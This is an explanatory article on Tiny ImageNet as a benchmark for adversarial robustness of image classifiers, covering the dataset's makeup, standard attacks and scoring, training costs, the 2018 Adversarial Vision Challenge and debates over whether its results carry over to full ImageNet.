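# Tiny ImageNet as a benchmark for adversarial robustness: what its resolution and class count do to attack and defence results

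## What Tiny ImageNet contains and how robustness is scored on it

Tiny ImageNet is a collection of colour photographs, 64 pixels on a side, that researchers use to train and test image classifiers, which are programs that assign each picture one label from a fixed list. The photographs come from ImageNet, a far larger collection, and cover 200 of its 1,000 classes. Tiny ImageNet falls in size between ImageNet and the two CIFAR datasets, whose images are only 32 pixels on a side. Many researchers therefore use it to study adversarial robustness, which is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right label when someone deliberately makes small changes to the image to cause an error.

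### The images

Tiny ImageNet began as coursework for CS231n, Stanford University's course on neural networks for computer vision. Stanford first taught the course in the winter of 2015, according to its home page. Students had to finish with a project, and those without an idea of their own could take on the Tiny ImageNet Challenge. In Stanford CS231n's *Course Project*, the instructors promised to run the challenge much like ImageNet's own competition, with a server to score predictions and a class leaderboard. Papers usually cite Le and Yang (2015), a report from the course, as *DANCE* (2024), a paper on shrinking training sets, does. Other papers credit different people, so reference lists don't reliably show whether two papers used the same data.

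Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, each with 500 training images, 50 validation images and 50 test images, for totals of 100,000, 10,000 and 10,000, according to one of the course's assignments, notebook.community's *TinyImageNet and Ensembles*. The course staff shrank every picture to 64 by 64 pixels and withheld the labels of the test images. Those labels are still withheld, and every test image in the Hugging Face copy has the placeholder label −1, according to the *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet*. Papers report accuracy on the validation images instead.

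The students who did get test scores saw that the two sets can disagree. Boin, in *Tiny ImageNet Challenge*, a report from the course, describes an ensemble of 11 networks that scored 49.02% on the validation images and 44.0% on the test images, good for fifth place on the leaderboard at the time. Boin thought the gap too wide for chance and had no explanation that he found convincing. (The rules also barred networks that had already learned from other data, a restriction that later users of the dataset have often dropped.)

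The table compares Tiny ImageNet with related datasets. Input dimension is the number of values in one image, which is height times width times three because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The CIFAR-10 figures come from Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, and those for CIFAR-100 and for ImageNet's image size come from *HODA* (2021), a paper on model theft. ImageNet's classes vary in size, and the table gives the range reported in *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017). The same researchers made ImageNet64, which keeps all of ImageNet's classes and images but shrinks the images to 64 by 64 pixels, and ImageNet32, which shrinks them to 32 by 32.

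| Dataset | Image size | Input dimension | Classes | Training images per class | Training images in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 100 | 500 | 50,000 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 200 | 500 | 100,000 |
| ImageNet64 | 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 1,000 | 732 to 1,300 | about 1.2 million |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1,000 | 732 to 1,300 | about 1.2 million |

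Very few pairs of rows differ in only one respect. ImageNet and ImageNet64 are one such pair, with the same classes and photographs at different resolutions. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet have the same number of training images per class, but Tiny ImageNet has twice as many classes and four times the input dimension. Full ImageNet has five times as many classes as Tiny ImageNet, roughly two and a half times as many images per class and about twelve times the input dimension. If a defence does worse on one of these two datasets than on the other, we cannot tell from the scores alone which of these differences is responsible.

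The name Tiny ImageNet also does not guarantee a particular image resolution. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications* (2026) trains on random 32 by 32 patches of the Tiny ImageNet images, and *Connectivity-Optimized Representation Learning via Persistent Homology* (2019) resizes all images, including those from ImageNet, to 32 by 32.

A Tiny ImageNet classifier may get a third or more of its images wrong before anyone attacks it. In *DenseNet Models for Tiny ImageNet Classification*, Abai and Rajmalwar (2019) note that people struggle to find the object in some of the images. They trained networks from scratch on Google's free computing service. A standard network, ResNet-34, reached 99.8% accuracy on the training images but only 33.5% on the validation images, so it had nearly memorised the 500 examples per class and generalised poorly. Two custom designs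 with heavy data augmentation, such as random crops, rotations and noise, reached 59.5% and 62.7%. Many of the remaining mistakes were between similar classes, such as Labrador and golden retrievers or Egyptian and tabby cats, because 64×64 images do not hold enough detail to tell them apart. Other mistakes were on images that contained two objects, such as a plate of fruit with both a banana and an orange. Networks that are pretrained or trained with more computing power do better.

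### What counts as an attack

Write $x$ for an image, with its values scaled to run from 0 to 1, $y$ for its true label and $f$ for the classifier. An adversarial example is an altered image $x' = x + \delta$ for which

$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon .$$

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, and the double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of that change.

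*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three definitions, including the one above. The first requires only that the prediction change, the second that the classifier get the altered image's own true label wrong, and the third, used above, that the new prediction differ from the original image's true label. According to the paper, the three nearly coincide for a highly accurate classifier, because its predictions mostly match the true labels. Classifiers easily meet that condition on CIFAR-10, but it is doubtful that they do on Tiny ImageNet. If a classifier already mistakes a Labrador for a golden retriever and an attack changes its answer to "tabby", the attack has changed the prediction without making a correct one wrong.

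The size of an attacker's change to an image is usually measured with one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value in the image, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every red, green and blue value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an L2 limit lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or all of them a little.

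These budgets scale differently with image size. If every one of $n$ values changes by $\varepsilon$, the L2 length of the change is $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. At 8/255, that is about 1.7 on a CIFAR image, 3.5 on a Tiny ImageNet image and 12.2 on an ImageNet image at 224 by 224. An L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, allows each value to change by 2.3 steps out of 255 on CIFAR, 1.2 on Tiny ImageNet and only 0.3 on ImageNet. "The same budget" on two datasets therefore means little unless the norm is stated. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who work with L2, also express the change as a mean squared error, $\varepsilon^2/n$, where $\varepsilon$ is the L2 length, to compare images of different sizes.

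Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows and wants. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can use them to compute gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each input value affects the output. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights and must either query the network and work from its outputs, or craft the image on a substitute network and hope that it transfers to the target. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "school bus", and usually needs a larger change to the image.

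### Five attacks

Most papers use the same few methods. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, 2022) describes five of them side by side.

FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the training loss $J$, which measures how wrong the network's answer is, and moves every input value by the full budget $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss: $x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y))$. It takes little compute, but it can miss the most damaging perturbation when the loss surface curves within the budget.

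PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of the same kind, usually from a random starting point inside the budget. After each step it moves the image back to the nearest point within both the budget and the valid pixel range. More steps and random restarts make the attack stronger but slower.

The Carlini-Wagner attack instead looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Its common L2 form minimises the squared size of the change plus a constant $c$ times a penalty that is positive while the true class outscores every other class. A binary search finds the smallest $c$ that still yields a misclassification.

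DeepFool also looks for a minimal change. It approximates the classifier as linear around the current image, moves the image to the nearest class boundary under that approximation, and repeats until the label flips. It is untargeted by design and much faster than Carlini-Wagner.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence: two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and use different losses, a minimal-change attack called FAB, and Square Attack, a black-box method that needs only the network's outputs. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four. AutoAttack has become the usual standard because it leaves the evaluator almost nothing to tune. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank CIFAR-10 defences at an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

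The choice of attack hardly matters until the network has a defence. Lorenz and colleagues attacked ordinarily trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet32 and ImageNet64. AutoAttack, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner each succeeded on 100% of the images they sampled, and even single-step FGSM succeeded on 95% or more. Success rates for the two families of attack are also not directly comparable. An attack that searches for the smallest change, with no limit on its size, will nearly always succeed eventually, so its success rate is informative about robustness only when the evaluator discards changes that exceed the budget.

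### Three scores and one identity

Clean accuracy, $A$, is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy, $R$, is the share of all test images that it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Attack success rate, $S$, is the share of the correctly labelled images that the attack turns into errors. An image survives if the classifier had it right to begin with and the attack then fails on it, so

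$$R = A \times (1 - S).$$

The identity assumes that images the classifier already gets wrong stay wrong under attack, which is reasonable because the attacker can leave them unchanged. This means robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

Attack success rates alone can make two classifiers look equally robust when their robust accuracies differ. Suppose two classifiers are tested on 10,000 images, with clean accuracies of 90% and 50%, and an attack succeeds on 40% of the images each one classifies correctly. The first starts with 9,000 correct answers, loses 3,600 and keeps 5,400, a robust accuracy of 54%. The second starts with 5,000, loses 2,000 and keeps 3,000, a robust accuracy of 30%.

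Papers also disagree on what to divide by. Lorenz and colleagues divide by all test images and say that their rate carries the same information as robust accuracy, seen from the attacker's side. On that reading it is $1 - R$, which gives 46% for the first classifier and 70% for the second. A paper could also count only the answers that the attack flipped and still divide by all images. That gives 36% and 20%, which makes the second classifier look safer. The three conventions lie within 10 points of one another for the classifier with 90% clean accuracy, but spread over 50 points for the one with 50%. The choice of definition therefore matters little on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny ImageNet, where clean accuracy is lower, it can change which of two defences appears better.

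Success rates can also make a defence look better than it is when the defence lowers clean accuracy. Suppose a classifier has 60% clean accuracy and an attack succeeds on 60% of the images it classifies correctly, which leaves 24% robust accuracy. A defence that lowers both clean accuracy and the success rate to 40% also leaves 24% robust accuracy. The success rate has improved by 20 points, but the classifier resists the attack on no more images than before and misclassifies many more clean ones. It is therefore more useful to report clean and robust accuracy together, and the success rate can be calculated from them.

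Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. A stronger attack can lower the figure but not raise it, so every published value is an upper limit on the share of images that are safe within the budget. Certified accuracy, the share of images for which a proof rules out any successful change within the budget, gives a lower limit.

### What is in dispute

Researchers disagree about whether a result on Tiny ImageNet predicts a result on full-size images. They want it to mainly because adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated throughout training, takes a lot of compute even on small images. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that the best training settings stay similar when ImageNet is downsampled, which is some encouragement, though they studied ordinary training and not robustness. Lorenz and colleagues argue that low-resolution results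 do not generalise well, because in their tests gradient-based attacks became easier to detect as images grew; they used downsampled ImageNet and face photographs, not Tiny ImageNet. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report that adversarial examples become easier to construct as input dimension rises. If that holds generally, robust accuracy measured at 64 pixels would be too optimistic for 224. Part of the disagreement is over what "predicts" should mean. Hardly anyone expects the percentage to carry over between datasets with such different numbers of classes and images. A weaker and more useful hope is that the better of two defences on Tiny ImageNet is also the better one on ImageNet, which can be true even if the absolute scores drop.

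## The case for a test between CIFAR and ImageNet

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2020) why they chose Tiny ImageNet for a 2018 public contest between attacks and defences. Training and evaluating models on ImageNet takes so much computing power that it would have kept many people from entering. CIFAR-10's images are so small that even humans often find them hard to recognise. Tiny ImageNet eased both problems and was free to download.

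The complaint that CIFAR-10 images are hard to recognise matters more for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. An adversarial example is a problem because a person still sees a dog in an image that the classifier now labels a banana. If nobody can make out the dog in the original, it is hard to say what the classifier got wrong. Tiny ImageNet's images have four times as many pixels, which helps, although Abai and Rajmalwar noted that people struggle with some of these too. Its classes are also more like ImageNet's. A CIFAR-10 classifier mostly has to separate things as different as frogs, ships and trucks, while Tiny ImageNet includes several breeds of dog and cat, so a defence has to work on classes that look nearly the same. CIFAR-100 also has many classes, but its images are only 32×32 pixels.

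### What a training run costs

A convolutional network does roughly the same work at every position in an image, so the computation needed for training grows with the number of pixels. One pass over the training set covers about 51 million pixels for CIFAR-10 (50,000 images), about 410 million for Tiny ImageNet, and about 64 billion for ImageNet (about 1.28 million images at 224 by 224). By this count, a pass over Tiny ImageNet takes 8 times as much computation as a pass over CIFAR-10, and a pass over ImageNet takes about 157 times as much as a pass over Tiny ImageNet.

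Adversarial training with ten-step PGD processes each image ten times to build the adversarial example and once more to update the network's weights, so each pass through the training set takes about eleven times as much computation as standard training. The network then processes 0.56 billion pixels per pass for CIFAR-10, 4.5 billion for Tiny ImageNet and roughly 700 billion for ImageNet.

*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reports how long such runs take on a single NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The table gives the hours needed for 100 passes over the data with a small network (ResNet-18 for the two CIFAR datasets and a close variant for Tiny ImageNet). N-FGSM adds strong random noise to each image and then takes one gradient step. TRADES, described below, takes ten steps and uses a different loss.

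| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.57 | 0.92 | 2.06 |
| N-FGSM, one step | 0.58 | 1.21 | 2.66 |
| PGD, ten steps | 2.34 | 5.66 | 11.29 |
| TRADES, ten steps | 3.50 | 7.17 | 16.55 |

A ten-step run on Tiny ImageNet finishes overnight on hardware that a university laboratory can easily afford. Research takes many runs because new methods must be compared with older ones. The Tiny ImageNet comparison by You and Lee includes 22 trained networks, and the listed times total 159 hours, or less than a week on one card.

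These times grow more slowly than the pixel counts. Ten-step training on Tiny ImageNet took 4.8 times as long as on CIFAR-10, rather than the 8 times expected from the count, and 5.5 times as long as ordinary training, rather than the expected 11. Short runs probably spend much of their time on other work, such as loading images. The timings are also rough. Ten-step training took more than twice as long on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, although the two datasets have the same number of pixels. With a much larger network, WideResNet-34-10, training took almost the same time on both, about 24 hours. That is twice as long as training the small network on Tiny ImageNet, so a laboratory that has the compute to train the larger network on CIFAR can also train a small one on Tiny ImageNet.

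You and Lee did not train on ImageNet, but the time it would take can be roughly estimated from their figures. ImageNet has about 13 times as many images as Tiny ImageNet, so the ten-step run would take about six days if each image took no longer to process. If processing time grew in proportion to the number of pixels, the run would take 74 days. The actual time is probably between the two, since standard ImageNet networks shrink the picture in their first layers to reduce computation. Training all 22 networks on the same card would take between 12 weeks and nearly three years.

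Training time is a weaker argument for an intermediate benchmark when the method is single-step. By the same estimate, N-FGSM would take between a day and a half and two and a half weeks on ImageNet. A small laboratory could manage one or two such runs, enough to check a finished method on full-size images after developing it on smaller ones.

### The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge

The contest that Brendel and colleagues organised ran from July to November 2018 as part of NeurIPS. They worried that many defences looked robust only because they had been tested with weak attacks. Some defences, for example, hide or distort the gradients that an attack follows, so the attack fails even though adversarial examples still exist nearby. Cryptographers judge a system by whether people who have studied it can break it, and the organisers wanted the same test for classifiers. They let attackers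 adapt to each model, whereas attackers in an earlier contest, in 2017, could not query the models and had to make images that would fool as many of them as possible.

The contest had three tracks, for defences, untargeted attacks and targeted attacks. In their proposal for the contest, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) illustrate the danger of a targeted attack with a \$10 cheque that a machine reads as \$1,000,000.

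The attacks were black-box. For each picture to be altered, an attacker could send a model up to 1,000 images and got back only the predicted label, with no gradients or confidence scores. Models had to be deterministic and could not store earlier queries, which ruled out defences that rely on random answers or on recognising an attacker's earlier queries. The organisers collected new photographs for testing instead of using Tiny ImageNet's own, and kept the 500 images for the final ranking secret until the contest was over.

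The score measured how large a change an attacker needed. For a model $m$, the organisers ran the five best attacks, $A_5$, on each test image $s$ and kept the altered image $\hat{s}_a$ that was closest to the original in L2 distance. The model's score was the median of these distances over the set of test images $S$:

$$\text{score}(m) = \operatorname*{median}_{s \in S} \; \min_{a \in A_5} \lVert \hat{s}_a - s \rVert_2 .$$

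A higher score was better for a defence. An attack's score was the median distance it achieved over all test images and the five best models, so a lower score was better. If an attack failed on an image, the organisers recorded the distance to a plain grey picture instead.

Under the rules on AIcrowd's contest page, *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* (2018), a defence also received a distance of zero for any image it already misclassified before an attack. This makes the score depend heavily on clean accuracy on a dataset as hard as Tiny ImageNet. A model with clean accuracy below 50% scores zero however well it resists attack, because more than half of its distances are zero. With 60% clean accuracy, 40 images in every 100 count as zero, and the median distance falls among the most fragile sixth of the other 60. With 90%, it falls near the middle of the correctly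 classified images. The TRADES network in You and Lee's tests, which has a clean accuracy of 46.7%, would have scored zero if it had done no better on the contest's photographs.

Even with small images, the evaluation required a lot of computing time. Brendel and colleagues calculate that testing 100 attacks against 100 models, with 200 images and 1,000 queries per image, would require 2 billion queries. At the permitted 40 milliseconds each, that is 925 days on one graphics processor. Instead, they tested every attack against every model on 10 images, dropped the worse half of the models and attacks, tested the rest on 20 images, and continued in this way until ten of each remained for a full evaluation. This cut the maximum time to 82 days, and Amazon donated \$65,000 of computing time.

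### The winning entries

The defence track drew 352 participants, the untargeted track 96 and the targeted track 63. Together they sent in well over three thousand submissions.

A team from the company Petuum and Carnegie Mellon University won the defence track with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that splits the loss in two:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, \ell(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x), f(x')\big) \right].$$

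Here $f(x)$ is the network's scores for all the classes, and $\ell$ is a loss that grows as its two arguments disagree. The first term rewards the right answer on the clean image. The second penalises the largest shift in the network's output that an attacker can cause within the budget, whether or not the original answer was right. A smaller $\lambda$ puts more weight on robustness and usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat. The final entry combined three networks of different depths. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), the team's paper on the method, reports that it beat the runner-up by 11.41% in mean distance, though the official score was the median.

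The second-placed team, Wilson, from Tsinghua University, trained on adversarial examples made with the network's own gradients and on others made using different networks. It also combined three networks, mainly to recover the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. The third-placed team, JeromeR, from ÉTS Montreal, fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet, using the closest adversarial examples that its attack could find.

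JeromeR won the untargeted attack track. The team built adversarial examples on a collection of its own networks, then queried the target model to find how far it had to move in the direction of each example before the prediction changed. A random search along the class boundary then made the best perturbation smaller. The team found that directions from adversarially trained networks worked much better than those from ordinary ones. The Petuum team won the targeted track in a similar way, with its own TRADES networks as substitutes, so its defence research helped it in both defence and attack.

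A Tiny ImageNet image has 12,288 values, which is a lot to search with 1,000 queries. Cheng and Dong of Tsinghua, the runners-up in the untargeted track, cut this to 300 by drawing random noise on a 10 by 10 grid. They then enlarged the noise to 40 by 40 and placed it in the middle of the picture, where the main object usually is.

AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* (2018) lists the five best attack scores as 1.600, 1.639, 2.124, 2.224 and 2.293. The leaderboard omits the teams and the round, so these may not be the final standings. The scores are L2 distances, and distances this small only make sense if pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. On that scale, changing every value in the image by 3.7/255 gives a distance of 1.600, which is less than half the L2 distance that an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows. The best attack needed no more than this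 on a typical image, against the strongest defences in the contest and using only the predicted labels.

Brendel and colleagues concluded that both attacks and defences had improved a great deal. The winning defences beat the baseline models by a wide margin under the contest's rules. With 1,000 queries, the winning attacks came much closer than the baseline attacks to matching attacks that had full access to the network. But when the organisers attacked the winning defences with full access, only a small part of the improvement remained. Even under the contest's rules, the changes that fooled the winning defences were sometimes hard to see, as in a picture of a parking meter. The organisers warned that hiding a deployed system's internals or limiting queries does not by itself make it safe.

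The contest did not test whether the same defences would have won on ImageNet, but there is some evidence that one of the attacks works on full-size images if it is allowed more queries. Brunner and Diehl, who came second in the targeted track, had biased their random search towards smooth patterns and towards the gradients of a substitute network. *Guessing Smart* (2018), the paper on the method, reports that with 15,000 queries per image, the attack succeeded on 60% of ImageNet images of 299 by 299 pixels with both biases and 33% without them. At the contest's limit of 1,000 queries, which had been enough at 64 pixels, the rates were 8% and 3%.

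The contest's dataset and score also stayed in use after it ended. *Curls & Whey* (2019), a paper on black-box attacks, reports median L2 distances and credits the measure to the challenge. *Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal* (2021) does the same. Both papers test on 2,000 Tiny ImageNet images, ten per class, and on full ImageNet. Attack papers can add full ImageNet with little compute because they need no adversarial training.

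### The third dataset in recent papers

Papers on training methods more often stop at Tiny ImageNet. You and Lee test on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, as do Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, who call the three "benchmark datasets". Neither paper explains what Tiny ImageNet adds when describing its experiments, and You and Lee credit the dataset to a 2011 paper on reading digits in photographs, which predates it. Researchers probably choose Tiny ImageNet partly out of habit. Zhao and colleagues follow the training settings of earlier work so that their comparisons are fair, and a new method is easiest to compare on the datasets that competing methods were tested on.

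Both papers also do their detailed analysis on CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues use it to find which training images cause single-step training to collapse, and You and Lee use it to study how sharply the loss changes around an image. Both papers then use Tiny ImageNet to check that the finished method works on another dataset.

Good results on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to Tiny ImageNet. Zhao and colleagues' method lowers the training target for the most likely wrong class by one divided by the number of classes. That is 0.1 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.005 on Tiny ImageNet, so a good result with ten classes is weak evidence of how this part of the method behaves with 200. In the 2018 contest, Team Wilson had a technique in which several networks learn from one another during adversarial training. It gave promising results on CIFAR-10 but only a marginal improvement on Tiny ImageNet.

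You and Lee ran into a similar problem. They replace the usual adversarial training loss with an upper bound on it, which pushes the network harder towards robustness. On CIFAR-10 they report two versions, one that keeps the bound throughout training and one that gradually returns to the usual loss. On Tiny ImageNet they report only the second, because the first reduced clean accuracy too much. They dropped the first version for the same reason on CIFAR-100, where a ten-step training run takes half as long as on Tiny ImageNet.

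## The case against reading its results as ImageNet results

Poor results on Tiny ImageNet are hard to explain. The version of You and Lee's loss that worked only on CIFAR-10 failed on CIFAR-100 too, where the images are no larger, so larger images can't be the whole explanation. But CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and a tenth as many training images per class, and either or both of these differences could be the cause. Sceptics hold that nearly every comparison with Tiny ImageNet has this problem.

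### Several differences at once

Tiny ImageNet has both higher resolution and more classes than CIFAR-100. Suppose a defence has 25% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 18% on Tiny ImageNet. The drop might come from the 9,216 extra input values the attacker can change, or from the 100 extra classes into which the attacker can push an image. ImageNet has higher resolution and more classes still, but it also has more images per class. More images per class should raise accuracy and more classes should lower it, so the effects may cancel, and a defence could score the same on both datasets even if resolution had a large effect.

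Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues object to earlier research on input dimension because much of it compared datasets with different content. Papers outside robustness research also don't separate the effects of resolution and class count. *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories* (2022), on replacing a training set with a few synthetic images, calls Tiny ImageNet a much harder task than earlier datasets and cites its 200 classes and its resolution together.

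The network often changes along with the dataset. *Multiclass non-Adversarial Image Synthesis, with Application to Classification from Very Small Sample* (2020) uses the same standard classifier, ResNet-20, across datasets so that differences in accuracy reflect its own method. The exception is Tiny ImageNet, which, according to the paper, needs a larger network.

### Lost detail and doubtful labels

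Most ImageNet photographs are around 500 by 400 pixels, according to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). A 64 by 64 copy has about 2% as many pixels, and an object 50 pixels wide in the original is about 6 pixels wide in the copy.

Abai and Rajmalwar found that their network was most accurate on objects that filled the frame. Its six worst classes were plunger, umbrella, water jug, bucket, wooden spoon and bannister, with accuracies between 25% and 32%. Lost detail probably explains some of this, but household objects also tend to be photographed with other things. Some errors would occur at any resolution. For example, the network labelled a meatloaf as a plate when the picture showed both, and it labelled convertibles as sports cars, which is accurate for many of them.

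ImageNet's labels have faults even at full size. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) points out that many photographs show several equally prominent objects but have only one label, and that some separate classes cover essentially identical groups of images. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) adds that some validation images are exact copies of training images, which rewards a network for memorising.

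Wrong labels seem fairly rare in ImageNet. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators checked 10,000 images. For 150 of them, nobody thought the labelled object was in the picture, and in a second, more detailed exercise, nobody chose the label for 119. A search aimed at suspicious images turns up more problems. In *Confident Learning* (2019), an algorithm flagged training images, and people who checked 500 of them found that 58% had a wrong label, more than one valid label or a badly defined class.

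Models can still reach high accuracy at full size despite these faults. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, note that the best models exceed 95% once researchers correct for ambiguous and wrong labels. They also find that the proportion of errors that are severe falls as ordinary accuracy rises, so a weak classifier's mistakes are more often real ones. If about 1.5% of labels are wrong, label errors explain very little of the 37% of Tiny ImageNet images that Abai and Rajmalwar's better network got wrong. It is not known how many correct labels become doubtful at 64 pixels, and counts made on ImageNet itself can't show this.

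Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, looked for bad labels in Tiny ImageNet. Their method measures how far the network's score for an image's given label exceeds its highest score for any other label, and averages this margin over training. A dog labelled "bird" gets a low average because the correctly labelled dogs train the network to predict "dog". To set the cutoff, they put some images into a fake extra class and measure their margins. Removing the flagged images improved accuracy on Tiny ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, where removing 13% of the training data reduced the test error by 1.2 points. However, in tests with planted label errors, bad labels were hardest to find on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet when there were few of them, as is probably true of the real datasets. Some of the flagged images may be correctly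 labelled but difficult.

Bad labels and unrecognisable objects lower the absolute score of every defence, but they should distort the ranking less, since all the defences are tested on the same images.

### Many classes and few photographs

A third view is that Tiny ImageNet mainly tests learning many classes from little data, so low scores on it are weak evidence about the effects of resolution. Researchers tend to assume this more than they argue for it. *GenFormer* (2024) comes closest to arguing for it. It treats Tiny ImageNet as a small dataset and tries to make transformers, a type of network, more robust by adding artificial training images from a generator trained on Tiny ImageNet itself.

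Abai and Rajmalwar's ResNet-34 is good evidence for this view. It nearly memorised its training images, so it could evidently tell them apart at 64 pixels, but it had too few examples to generalise from.

ImageNet64 provides a second piece of evidence, because its images are the same size as Tiny ImageNet's. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained a network with 6.2 million parameters on it and reached 60.5% accuracy on 1,000 classes. Abai and Rajmalwar's better network had 11.8 million parameters and reached 62.7% on only 200 classes. If 64 pixels were the main limit, having five times as many classes should have lowered accuracy by far more than two points. The difference was most likely so small because ImageNet64 has almost 13 times as many training images. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained for 6.4 days on one graphics card, while Abai and Rajmalwar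 used a free service that cut them off every 12 hours.

The amount of training data can also change how much a defence appears to reduce clean accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained networks on subsets of different sizes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images and lowered it when there were many. The benefit was less pronounced on photographs. Still, a defence that barely reduces clean accuracy on a small dataset may reduce it much more on a large one, and a method that works by making up for scarce data may help little on ImageNet.

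The third view goes too far if it treats scarce training data and resolution as rival explanations. Tsipras and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in which the extra training data needed for robustness grows with input dimension. If that holds for photographs, 500 images per class fall further short of what robustness needs at 64 pixels than at 32, and resolution causes part of the shortage.

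### Datasets that change one property

Changing one property while holding the others fixed can separate these explanations. Downsampled ImageNet changes only the resolution, keeping every class and every image. The table gives clean accuracies grouped by network size, calculated from the error rates that Chrabaszcz and colleagues report.

| Parameters in the network | 16 × 16 | 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 |
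|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.4 million | 23.0% | 32.0% | 37.7% |
| 1.6 million | – | 43.1% | 50.2% |
| about 9 million | 40.1% | 54.6% | – |
| about 37 million | – | 59.0% | 67.7% |

Going from 32 to 64 pixels adds 6 to 9 points of accuracy when the number of parameters stays about the same, although the researchers also added layers for the larger images. The choice of network matters a good deal too. Their best network at 32 pixels matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012, on full-size images with roughly 50 times as many pixels.

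ImageNet64 is a better stand-in for ImageNet than Tiny ImageNet is, but it saves much less computation. The largest network took 22 days to train on one GPU. Ten-step adversarial training needs eleven times the computation, so it would take about eight months on the same GPU. Training on Tiny ImageNet takes little computation mostly because the dataset has so few images.

Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff instead restored the resolution. For *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (2019), they built Tiny ImageNet Full-Sized, which has 200 ImageNet classes with 450 training images each, cropped to 224 by 224. Training the same network on each dataset, this one and Tiny ImageNet, would come close to testing the effect of resolution alone. Their robustness scores are hard to compare with others because the only adversarial attack they used was single-step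 FGSM, and the strength they treated as realistic was 0.001, about a thirtieth of the usual 8/255.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same photographs to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels and trained a separate model at each size. They used four types of network, each with no defence and with three defences. This is the most careful of the designs for isolating resolution, but their three datasets have only 10, 15 and 30 classes. The equivalent design for class count uses subsets of ImageNet's classes and keeps the images unchanged.

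Restricted ImageNet keeps ImageNet's resolution and merges classes. Tsipras and colleagues introduced it because adversarial training on all of ImageNet was too hard and took too much computation. They say there are 8 merged classes but list 9: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, use the same list and say there are 9.

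The listed groups cover 203 original classes, about as many as Tiny ImageNet has, but the tasks are very different. Mistaking a Labrador for a golden retriever is an error on Tiny ImageNet but not on Restricted ImageNet, where both are "dog". The groups are also uneven, with 118 of the 203 classes in "dog" and only 3 in "frog". ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so unless the evaluator balanced the groups, a program that always answered "dog" would be right 58% of the time. Its robust accuracy would also be 58%, because no attack could change its answer.

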